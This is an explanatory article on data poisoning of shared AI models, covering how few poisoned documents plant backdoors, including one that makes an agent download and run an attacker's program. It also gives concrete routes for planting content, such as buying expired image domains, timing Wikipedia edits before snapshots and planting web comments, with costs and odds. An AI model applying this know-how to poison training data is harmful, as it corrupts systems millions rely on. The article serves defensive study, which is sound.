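# How much influence one user or a coordinated group can gain over a shared AI model

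## How a shared model learns from its users, and how influence is measured

A large language model is a computer program that learns from examples how to generate text. During training, the developer's software adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights, until the output is close enough to the examples. A company then uses the finished weights to run a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. The model is shared because everyone who uses the chatbot gets answers from the same weights, so if one person causes a change in them, it affects all the other users. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, called such a model a single point of failure for the millions of people who depend on it.

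Much of the training material comes from people outside the company who write web pages, chat with the product or rate its answers. A contributor is any person or organisation that supplies such material, whether through one account or many. Nearly all contributors supply honest data, meaning that they are not trying to steer the system, but a few might try. The question is how few documents, accounts or votes they would need to change what the system does for everyone. The same question applies to online shops that recommend products based on customer ratings, and to public leaderboards that rank AI models by popular vote.

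### Where outside contributions enter

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. Most of that text comes from the public web. Common Crawl, a non-profit, copies web pages and gives the copies away. Its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, collected over two weeks. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists public forums, blogs and posts among the company's sources. So anyone who can post a comment can put text where a model may later learn from it.

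Developers filter web text before training a model on it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes this filtering in unusual detail for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its training data. The developers started with 252.6 billion web documents. Rules about blocked addresses, length, odd symbols, repetition and language cut these to 38.8 billion. Removing exact and near copies left 9.7 billion, and selection by topic and quality left 3.15 billion. Many of the original documents were captures of the same page at different dates, so the overall ratio of about one in eighty is not the chance that a given page is kept. If someone plants the same passage word for word on a thousand sites, very few copies remain after filtering, perhaps one. But a planted page that the quality filter rates highly may enter the training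 several times, because the developers deliberately repeated their best material.

Fine-tuning comes next and uses far fewer examples, each a request paired with a good answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI used about 13,000 requests, some from customers who had tried an earlier version on its website, and hired contractors to write the answers. Olmo 3's Instruct models learned from 2,152,112 examples, of which 302,406, or about one in seven, started from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. The Olmo developers replaced answers from older models with answers from a newer one, so members of the public mainly contributed the questions, which gave them less influence than if they had also supplied the answers.

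After fine-tuning, developers commonly use preference data, records of which answers people liked or preferred. In the InstructGPT method, contractors ranked several answers to the same request, and the researchers then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. A reward model gives each answer a score $r$. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns two scores into the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

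$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%, and a lead of 2 points raises the chance for the higher-scoring answer to 88%. The main model then writes answers to further requests, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. A rating can therefore affect answers well beyond the ones people rated. InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings on about 33,000 requests and then scored answers that no person had ranked.

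A developer can also do without the separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced a method that adjusts the main model directly on each pair of answers, making the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable than they were under the earlier model. The method keeps the Bradley–Terry formula and weights each pair by how wrong the model currently is about it. If the model gives A a 90% chance of beating B, another vote for A has a weight of 0.1 and a vote for B has a weight of 0.9. A dissenting vote therefore moves the model more than a confirming one does, until the two sides balance.

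These preferences come from different sources. OpenAI hired 40 contractors for InstructGPT after a screening test. Ettinger and colleagues used AI models instead of human raters for their 259,922 preference pairs. In many pairs, the "preferred" answer is the one from a large model and the "rejected" answer is the one from a small model. Outsiders have no say in such a scheme, but the public has some say in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company trains ChatGPT further on people's conversations unless they opt out, and excludes business customers by default. Clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down can send the whole conversation to training even if the user has opted out. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, began asking consumers whether it may train on their chats and coding sessions. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* gives "better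 models for all users" as one purpose. Neither policy states how much weight a single conversation or click carries.

Outside text can also reach users without any training. In retrieval-augmented generation, which many chatbots use, the system searches the web for pages related to a user's question and the model answers using both the question and those pages. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that this allows changes to what a system knows without retraining. A developer can make such changes, and so can a stranger who edits a page that the search finds. Because the model's weights don't change, the effect ends when the page disappears or the search stops finding it. Until then, anyone whose question leads to that page may get the altered answer.

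### Poisoning, backdoors and false identities

Data poisoning means supplying training data with the intention of changing how the trained model behaves. Fans who fill a forum with praise for a car maker also shift the data, but this isn't poisoning because they are writing for other drivers.

Some poisoning aims at a general change, such as making a model favour one company's products whenever the subject comes up. A backdoor is narrower behaviour that a poisoned model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, which may be a word, a phrase or some other pattern. Wan and colleagues designed an attack in which the trigger could be a name such as James Bond. One aim was to make the model classify any text containing the name as favourable, even if the text was hostile. The model was supposed to work normally on everything else. Backdoors are hard to find because a tester who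 does not know the trigger sees nothing wrong. Vassilev and colleagues add that a trigger has to be rare in normal use, or it will make users suspicious.

In a Sybil attack, one party runs many fake identities. This threatens any system that counts each account as a separate person. The computer scientist John Douceur published the classic analysis of the problem in 2002.

### Documents, accounts and votes

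Researchers measure influence in documents (or training examples) when the attacker supplies text, in votes when the attacker supplies judgements, and in accounts when the system tracks who contributes. These units can't be converted at a fixed rate, because one person can hold a thousand accounts and each account can post a thousand comments. Documents also vary in length. Anthropic has pointed out that an attacker who could guarantee a place for one web page in the training data could make that page longer. Olmo 3's filters limit this by discarding documents that are too long, but 250 long documents can still contain more poisoned text than 250 short ones.

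An attempt counts as a success here when it changes the system's behaviour for people other than the one responsible. Talking a chatbot into an absurd answer changes only that conversation, and a chatbot's memory of a user's tastes affects only that user's account. Neither counts, because neither changes the shared weights. A backdoor does count, even though most users never set it off, because it works for anyone who types the trigger. The harm it does depends on the trigger. A backdoor triggered by a nonsense string stays inactive until someone deliberately enters that string, whereas one triggered by a well-known politician's name would go off in many innocent conversations. For a recommender or a leaderboard, an attempt succeeds if it changes the recommendations or rankings that other people see.

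### A fixed number or a share

People usually expected a crowd to dilute the influence of any one member, as it does in an average. If 1,000 people score a film from 0 to 10, one dishonest voter can shift the mean by at most 0.01, and among a million voters by at most 0.00001. Paired votes behave similarly. When 900 of 1,000 voters prefer answer A to answer B, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores give A a 90% chance of being preferred. Adding 50 dishonest votes for B lowers that to 86%, and it takes more than 800 to rank B above A.

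On this view an attacker needs a share of the total, and researchers used to state an attacker's strength as that share. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites an example in which the adversary controls 0.1% of the pretraining data. For Olmo 3, whose pretraining data contain 3.87 billion documents, 0.1% is nearly 3.9 million documents.

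The alternative is that success depends on the number of contributions the attacker makes, regardless of how much honest data surrounds them. A 2025 experiment by Anthropic and its partners made 250 documents a well-known figure. That is 0.025% of a corpus (a body of training text) of one million documents, and 0.000025% of a corpus of one billion. If an attacker needs a 0.025% share, growth from a million documents to a billion raises the requirement from 250 to 250,000, which makes the attack harder. If 250 documents are enough at any size, growth doesn't help. It probably makes matters worse, because the developer has to find the same 250 documents among a thousand times as many, and a larger corpus draws on more places where outsiders can write. The requirement could also grow more slowly than the corpus. If it grew with the square root of the corpus size, for example, it would rise from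 250 to about 7,900.

Honest data dilute an attack only if they bear on the same point. When a user votes between two answers that nobody else has compared, that vote is the only direct evidence about the pair. Similarly, if an attacker invents a trigger, no honest document shows what should follow it, so even a billion ordinary pages do not contradict what the attacker teaches the model. Dilution is more plausible for an attack on the reputation of a famous car maker, because honest writers have covered the company at length. For some attacks, then, a fixed number of malicious documents might be enough regardless of the amount of honest data, but only experiments can settle this, because a model could still fail to retain a pattern that appears once in many millions of documents.

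Shares also differ greatly between the stages of a single model's training, as Olmo 3's figures show.

| Stage | Size in Olmo 3 | 250 contributions as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3.87 billion documents | 0.0000065% |
| Fine-tuning (Instruct models) | 2,152,112 examples | 0.012% |
| Preference tuning (Instruct models) | 259,922 pairs | 0.096% |

The same 250 contributions make up a share of the training data about 1,800 times as large in fine-tuning as in pretraining. So even if influence depends on that share, the later stages are more exposed, provided an outsider can get anything into them.

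### What an attacker has to pay for

Even a small number of contributions can take a great deal of effort, which has three easily confused parts: producing the contributions, getting them accepted, and obtaining the identities to submit them under.

Producing the malicious documents is usually the easiest step for an attacker. Anthropic calls creating 250 of them trivial compared with creating millions. Software that removes duplicates makes this step a little harder, since the attacker has to write 250 different texts instead of copying one.

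Getting text into the training data is harder than putting it on a web page. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, separate placing text on a page from the text's survival through crawling, extraction and filtering. If each attempt ends up in the training data with probability $p$, an attacker who wants $n$ documents there needs about $n/p$ attempts. Getting 250 documents in would take 25,000 attempts if $p$ is one in a hundred, and 2.5 million if it is one in ten thousand. Anthropic likewise regards access to the training data as the main obstacle for attackers, ahead of the exact number of documents. Where a developer employs human checkers, poisoned examples must also get past them. Wan and colleagues therefore distinguish "dirty-label" poison, in which the answer attached to an example may be wrong, from "clean-label"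 poison, in which every answer is correct and a checker would have no reason to reject it.

How hard it is to use many identities depends on whether anyone checks them. A web crawler doesn't check who wrote a page, although the website may require an account to comment. Graf and colleagues compare their attacker to the operator of a social botnet, one person who runs many automated accounts through the same public interfaces as everyone else. When a system limits what each account can contribute, the main difficulty is getting enough accounts. Ouyang and colleagues accepted at most 200 requests per user ID, and their reinforcement learning stage used about 31,000 requests, all from customers. One account at the limit could have supplied about 0.6% of them. One person would have needed 16 accounts to supply a tenth, so how well the limit protected the model depended on how hard it was to open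 accounts.

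## The experiment in which 250 documents were enough

The figure of 250 documents comes from a joint experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and academic partners, published as *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch on text that contained a few poisoned documents, to test whether a backdoor depends on the number of those documents or on their share of the data.

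### Earlier studies that assumed a share

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the pretraining data. The team trained models of up to 7 billion parameters (the weights whose count is the usual measure of a model's size), then put them through fine-tuning and preference tuning on unpoisoned data. A backdoor that made the models write gibberish survived, even when the poisoned share was only 0.001%. A backdoor that made them comply with dangerous requests mostly did not survive. Souly and colleagues point out that Zhang's team trained every size of model on the same amount of text, so 0.1% meant the same quantity of poison for all of them. The experiment therefore could not separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the data.

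In *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) also measured poisoned data as a share of the training data. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation led models to make harmful medical claims more often, but did not lower their scores on standard medical tests. In one attack, that share was a million tokens out of 100 billion, spread over 2,000 machine-written articles that cost about five dollars to generate. The same share of a 2-trillion-token corpus would take 40,000 articles.

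Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning in LLMs*, looked at model size instead. They fine-tuned models of up to 72 billion parameters on data that included some harmful examples, and concluded that larger models are more susceptible. This complicates the argument from dilution. Developers train larger models on more text, so a fixed number of poisoned documents makes up a smaller share of it, but a larger model may also need fewer examples to learn something. It was unclear which effect would be stronger until someone varied model size and corpus size together.

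### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio called Chinchilla-optimal because it makes good use of a fixed computing budget. The smallest model was therefore trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on about 260 billion. The team put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each corpus. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount of text, to test the effect of extra clean data on a model of the same size. The eight combinations of model size and corpus size, each with three different numbers of poisoned documents, made 24 configurations. The team trained each one with three random seeds (different random starting points), for a total of 72 models.

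Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a short, unusual string that served as the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. A model that learns the pattern writes gibberish after the trigger and writes normally otherwise. This is a denial-of-service backdoor. Someone who puts the trigger on a web page could make a chatbot useless whenever it reads that page. The behaviour does little harm, and the team chose it largely because they could measure it during pretraining. They could not have measured a backdoor that makes a model comply with dangerous requests at that stage, since a model without safety training complies anyway.

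To measure gibberish, the team used perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text is. If $p_i$ is the probability that a model gives to the $i$-th token of a text with $N$ tokens, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

If every token has a probability of one in 20, the perplexity is 20. Perplexity is low for fluent text and very high for random tokens. The team had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end of the passage, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. From reading the outputs, they concluded that a rise of more than 50 means the text has visibly broken down.

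The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the 13B model's training data, or about one token in 620,000. The table shows the same calculation for the other model sizes and the rise in perplexity late in training, read from Anthropic's charts.

| Model | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Rise in perplexity with 250 documents |
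|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 240 |
| 2B | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 410 to 520 |
| 7B | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13B | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents and worked at every size with 250 or 500. The poisoned share of the training data fell more than twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest, but the backdoor did not get weaker, and with 250 documents it was weakest in the smallest model. With 500 documents, all four sizes ended with a rise of between 355 and 460.

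The runs with extra text are perhaps the better evidence, because they rule out model size as an explanation. The 600M models trained on 6, 12 and 24 billion tokens all started producing gibberish after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, so quadrupling the clean text made little difference.

The team tried three quantities of documents, one of which was 250, and the minimum lies somewhere between 100 and 250. The 7B and 13B models began producing gibberish after about 100 to 125 documents, so 150 might have been enough for them. The team put the documents straight into the corpus, so the experiment does not test whether an outsider could get them there. Still, if the number of documents is what matters, a developer needs a defence that limits the effect of a fixed number of them, such as training several models on separate parts of the corpus and having them vote.

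### German on command

Training large models from scratch is expensive, so Souly and colleagues ran further tests on Pythia, a family of open models from EleutherAI. EleutherAI published copies of each model saved at many points in training, and other researchers can resume training from any of them. The team took the 6.9B version from about halfway through training and continued with some poisoned text mixed in. This time the trigger switched the model's output from English to German, which is a more selective change than gibberish because the model still has to write sensible text.

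The team varied the share of poisoned samples between 0.1% and 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned samples switched language about equally often, whatever the share. Without the trigger, the models continued in English, and their scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed.

The concentration of poisoned samples in each training batch did matter. The training software processes a batch of samples (1,024 in Pythia's case) and then adjusts the model's weights once, which is called a gradient step. When the team raised the poisoned share of a batch from 10% to 50%, the model needed more poisoned samples in total before it learned the backdoor. In another test, about four batches made up entirely of poisoned samples, or roughly 4,100 samples, produced a high success rate.

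In the same test, the amount of earlier clean text again made little difference. The team started from copies of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 training batches, and held the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) constant. All three copies learned the backdoor after about four poisoned batches, although the last had seen four times as much clean text as the first.

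### A few dozen examples in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning uses far smaller datasets, and the attacker might be a contractor who writes examples for the developer. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger followed them. When they increased the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples the attack needed hardly changed. They found the same with GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that outsiders could fine-tune through a public service. For the German backdoor, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at each of three dataset sizes. Fifty examples are 5% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% of the largest.

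The team then searched by computer for simple formulas that fit the results. For Llama they got

$$S = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where $S$ is the success rate, $n$ the size of the dataset and $\beta$ the number of poisoned examples. As $\beta$ grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and $S$ approaches 0.86 for any $n$. If $n$ goes from 1,000 to 100,000, $\beta$ has to rise by only about 3.4 to keep $S$ where it was. So the required number does grow with the dataset in this formula, but extremely slowly, which is why the paper's title has "near-constant". The team warn that many other formulas would fit over the same range, so it would be unwise to extend this one to billions of examples.

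The learning rate had a much larger effect than the clean data. To reach an 80% success rate against GPT-3.5-turbo, 20 poisoned examples were enough at the highest learning rate tested, and 90 examples were enough at the lowest. An outside attacker does not choose the learning rate and usually does not know it.

### Why a fixed number might be enough

These experiments establish a pattern, but its cause is still uncertain. One hypothesis, based on the work of Bowen's team, is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which cancels the extra dilution. This may well partly explain why the 600M and 13B models behaved alike. It can't be the full explanation, because 600M models trained on three different amounts of text also behaved alike, even though they were all the same size.

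Souly and colleagues suggest that poisoning works only after a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. In a large corpus, 250 scattered documents land mostly in different batches, producing nearly 250 poisoned steps, while 4,100 samples packed into four batches produce only four. This would explain the effect of density in the Pythia tests. It also fits the models trained from scratch, since more clean text adds steps between the poisoned ones without removing any. The hypothesis doesn't explain why the clean steps in between don't undo the effect of the poisoned ones.

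A plausible explanation is that honest text does not contradict an invented trigger. An association that only a rare string activates hardly affects how well the model predicts ordinary pages, so training on those pages does little to remove it. The design of the Llama tests fits this account. The team included one honest refusal of a harmful request without the trigger for every poisoned example, and the clean data they increased were harmless instructions, which have no bearing on the trigger.

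Clean data may even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) studied how one copy of a model can pass a habit to another through text that seems unrelated to the habit. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user called Michael. A second copy trained only on these lists never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction. With this added data, the second copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

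Their explanation is statistical. In the poisoned examples, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so the data give no way of telling which of them goes with German. Clean lists without the name remove the ambiguity. Clarke and colleagues put this into a small regression model, in which the copy shows a fraction $L$ of the habit when it meets the trigger:

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

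Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how strongly training holds the model to its old behaviour on the task and on the trigger. With the team's illustrative values ($a = 50$, $c = 1{,}500$), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L = 0.03$. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises $L$ to 0.76.

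As the amount of clean data grows without limit, the last term disappears and $L$ approaches $1/(1 + c/n_p)$, which depends on the number of poisoned examples but not on their share of the data. The formula is a toy model of fine-tuning, and Clarke and colleagues did not offer it as an explanation of the 250 documents, but it shows how ordinary statistics can make a fixed number of poisoned examples enough.

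Clarke's results don't fully match those from pretraining, though. In Clarke's experiments, adding clean data weakened the backdoor again once a batch held fewer than one poisoned example on average. The 13B model in the 250-document experiment was trained on one poisoned document per billion tokens, far fewer than one per batch, and still learned the backdoor. Nobody seems to have explained the difference.

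In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculate how strong the trigger must be for a single artificial neuron as the poisoned share $\pi$ shrinks. For an image, the trigger's strength is roughly how visible it is. If the neuron can only reweight features it already has, the required strength grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$. If it can also form a new feature, in effect a detector for the trigger, the required strength grows only as $\pi^{-1/4}$. When the share falls to a hundredth of its original value, the trigger must be ten times as strong in the first case and about three times as strong in the second.

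They present this as the theoretical counterpart of the fixed number of documents. The theory makes it less surprising that small shares of the training data work, but it does not show that the number of documents needed stays constant. In their formula, a trigger of unchanged strength still needs an unchanged share, whereas the 13B models learned the same trigger as the 600M models from a share more than 20 times smaller.

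### Survival under further training

The 72 models never went through fine-tuning or safety training, so the main experiment does not show a backdoor in a finished chatbot. In smaller tests, Souly and colleagues continued to train the German-switching Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoor's success rate slowly declined. All the models started with a success rate close to 100%, but the speed of the decline depended on how the team had mixed in the poison. Because the team compared only three such mixtures, they drew no conclusion about which kind of poisoning lasts longest.

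Some freshly poisoned models also switched to German after strings that resembled the trigger, which might give the backdoor away. Training on clean data quickly removed these false alarms, but the backdoor faded slowly. If an attacker's text comes early in training, the backdoor may therefore end up weaker but harder to notice.

The order of the data had larger effects in fine-tuning. When all the poison came first and the clean examples followed, the backdoor in Llama eventually faded to almost nothing. When all the poison came last, 100 poisoned examples worked well but 20 did not, even though 20 had been enough to install the backdoor at the beginning. The team suspects that fine-tuning on clean data first makes the backdoor harder to learn, but says it has no good explanation. Poison spread evenly through the data worked best, and an attacker who can't control the order should expect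 this arrangement.

The team also imitated safety training by giving the models German questions with English answers. A hundred of these examples cut the attack's success rate on a poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and a larger set brought the rate for Pythia close to zero. This is encouraging, but the test was easier for the developer than a real case would be, because the corrective examples addressed exactly the behaviour the attacker had planted. A real developer knows to train against compliance with dangerous requests, but would not think to train against a behaviour it had no reason to expect.

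### Backdoors that make an agent act

Nobody appears to have repeated the pretraining experiment above 13B parameters, although leading models are much larger. Researchers have instead tried harder behaviours. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters from scratch and turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to download and run a program from the attacker's server. The team poisoned only the pretraining data, then put each model through clean fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. In the final test, they gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted the prompt as a success for the attacker if any try produced the command.

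The attack failed completely at all three model sizes with 250 documents. These documents were short, at about 200 tokens each, so 2,500 of them are a fairer match by volume for the 250 in the earlier experiment. But 2,500 did little better, with a highest success rate of 1.4% in a single run of the 4B model. With 50,000 documents and a rare string as the trigger, the rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest. Each of these figures comes from one training run, and they are too erratic to show whether the attack needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the training data.

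A dose of 0.1% of the corpus, about 500,000 documents, had a much larger effect. Hu and colleagues got their best results with a trigger that appears in ordinary work, a file path containing a company's name. The 4B agent ran the malicious command on 92.0% of such prompts after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference tuning and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. So a backdoor from pretraining can survive all three stages if the dose is large enough. The success rate also rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6B to 51.9% at 1.7B and 92.7% at 4B. All three models had the same corpus and the same amount of poison, so this supports Bowen's finding about larger models but doesn't settle whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters.

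The content of the poisoned documents mattered as much as the amount. The 92.7% result came from documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, in ordinary prose. When the team instead wrote sample conversations in which an assistant carried out the command, the same share of poisoned documents produced only 3.2%. The team suspects that later training on clean conversations overwrites a pattern of replying more easily than it corrects false knowledge.

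Unlike the gibberish experiment, this one involved a harder behaviour and tested the model after all the later training. Either difference could explain why 250 documents failed. Hu's results can't separate the two explanations because the behaviour can't be tested right after pretraining, when the model has not yet learned the format in which the agent receives its requests.

Fine-tuning experiments with agents do support a fixed number, but a higher one. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 runs that planted a hidden tool call, an unrequested action through outside software, in a 4B model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% success rate, even when the poison made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Near the boundary, the outcome depended on the random seed. Clean examples kept the backdoor from going off without its trigger. In 31 of the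 36 successful runs with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, the model made the hidden call on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger. An attacker who supplied most of the data would get a backdoor that went off with or without the trigger and was easy to spot.

Clarke's team likewise found a minimum of about 500 poisoned examples for one model and a few thousand for another, compared with 50 to 90 for GPT-3.5-turbo. These figures suggest that the number of poisoned examples can be the right measure of an attack, even though the number needed can differ more than tenfold between behaviours, models or training set-ups.

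### Changing what a model says without a trigger

An attacker who wants to change what a model tells everyone about a subject can't rely on a secret trigger. The training data will usually contain honest text on the same subject, so the poisoned documents are more likely to be diluted than in an attack that uses a trigger.

Diluting poisoned text with clean text clearly works against attempts to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training text without planting a backdoor and measured perplexity on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, $\Delta$, followed a power law in the poisoned share $\varepsilon$, roughly $\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^{a}$, where $C$ and $a$ depended on model size and training length. The damage goes to zero as the share does, so a few hundred bad documents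 among billions would do no measurable harm of this kind.

Facts that a model already knows are also fairly hard to overwrite. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the training of models between 0.5B and 7B parameters on true and false statements about 52 well-known facts. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer to 5–9% of the questions. This rose to 27–33% when half the statements were false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% were. Because the total amount of training was the same in every mixture, the number of false statements rose along with their share. The increase may therefore come from the larger number of false statements rather than from having fewer true ones to counteract them. The training text also contained only statements about these facts, unlike any web corpus.

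Graf and colleagues got different results for brand preferences. They repeated a set of 40 short texts favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, until the texts filled a chosen share of the pretraining data. They then measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring that company than to the same statement with the names swapped. Clean models did so 52–55% of the time. The results were reported by share, but each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the shares can be converted into numbers of poisoned tokens. The table lists some of the results in order of the number of poisoned tokens.

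| Model | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Shift towards the favoured company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 0.001% | 26,000 | +3.0 points |
| 260M | 0.001% | 104,000 | +6.5 points |
| 65M | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 points |
| 709M | 0.001% | 284,000 | +11.1 points |
| 65M | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 points |
| 709M | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 points |

The shift follows the number of poisoned tokens much more closely than their share of the training data. About 270,000 tokens moved the 65M and 709M models by similar amounts, although the share was ten times smaller for the larger model. This is only suggestive, because Graf and colleagues did not design the experiment to separate number from share, and larger models may simply learn more from each token. Even the smallest dose had some effect, so there is no sharp threshold like the one between 100 and 250 documents. The test also concerned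 a choice between two similar companies, where little else would push a model toward either one. A firmly established fact, or a moral value that appears in a great deal of text, might be much harder to change. No published experiment seems to vary the number and share of poisoned tokens independently for either.

Most of the shift also disappeared in fine-tuning, although the fine-tuning data included nothing specifically about these companies. At the highest dose, the 65M model kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points, and the 1.3B model kept only 2.6 of 19.0. By contrast, Hu's larger agents were more likely than the smaller ones to carry the backdoor through to the end, so model size alone does not predict whether later training will remove what an attacker has planted.

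## Getting planted content into training data and chatbot answers

The experiments with 250 documents left open whether an outsider could get poisoned text into a training corpus through the web, and most poisoning studies had assumed it was possible. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) checked this assumption against real datasets in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and found two ways for an outsider with little money to control part of a dataset.

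### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

One way to plant content in training data is through collections of captioned images, which developers use to train models that connect pictures with words. Because of cost, privacy and copyright, the publisher of such a collection often releases only a list of web addresses and captions. Anyone who wants the images has to download them from the original sites, perhaps years after the publisher looked at them. By then some site owners have stopped paying for their domain names. Anyone can buy an expired name and put a different image at the old address, while the published caption stays the same.

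LAION-400M lists 408 million images, and COYO-700M lists 747 million. By buying expired domains that had hosted some of these images, Carlini and colleagues could have controlled at least 0.01% of either dataset for $60 a year, which is about 41,000 images in LAION-400M and 75,000 in COYO-700M. For $1,000, they could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M and 0.10% of COYO-700M. COYO-700M was already vulnerable on the day it was released, because some domains had expired during the nearly one year its publisher spent collecting it.

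The team bought six domains from each dataset to see whether people still downloaded the images. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they served no images. To test the effect of poisoning, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of LAION-400M. A model trained on that copy misclassified the targeted picture in 60% of trials. Attacks meant to make a safety filter label a harmless picture as unsafe worked more than 90% of the time. The team tested only one dataset size, so the result doesn't show whether the number of replaced images or their share of the dataset mattered. They also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already poisoned them this way and found none.

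The other way to plant content is through Wikipedia. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots rather than the live site. These are complete copies of the encyclopedia, which Wikipedia released twice a month at the time of the study. If an article contains a false statement when it is copied, the statement stays in the snapshot even if an editor deletes it five minutes later. Articles were copied in a predictable order, so an outsider could usually tell to within about half an hour when a given article would be copied.

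Carlini and colleagues estimated from public editing records, without making any edits, that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits to English Wikipedia articles would get into a snapshot. The figure is better read as a chance of about one in fifteen for a single edit than as the share of Wikipedia one person could poison, since Wikipedia limits and blocks accounts that edit too much. The chance was higher in 22 of the 35 other languages they examined, and reached 25.3% in one.

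Dataset publishers can help prevent some of this by including a hash for each image, a short code calculated from the file that no longer matches if anyone alters it. Six datasets, including LAION-400M, added hashes after the team contacted their maintainers, and the team added an option to check them to the most popular download program. But the check also rejects most of the harmless images, because site owners often resize or re-encode their pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in an older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Three large collections released after the paper's first version had no hashes.

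For Wikipedia, the team proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day so that it could include trusted editors' corrections. They estimated that allowing a day for corrections instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but Wikimedia does not seem to have announced a change to its snapshots.

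### The odds for a planted comment

Buying a domain after Common Crawl has visited it changes nothing in the copy that developers download, so an attacker needs to have text on a page when the crawler arrives. Graf and colleagues estimated a planted comment's chance of reaching the training data by multiplying three probabilities:

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

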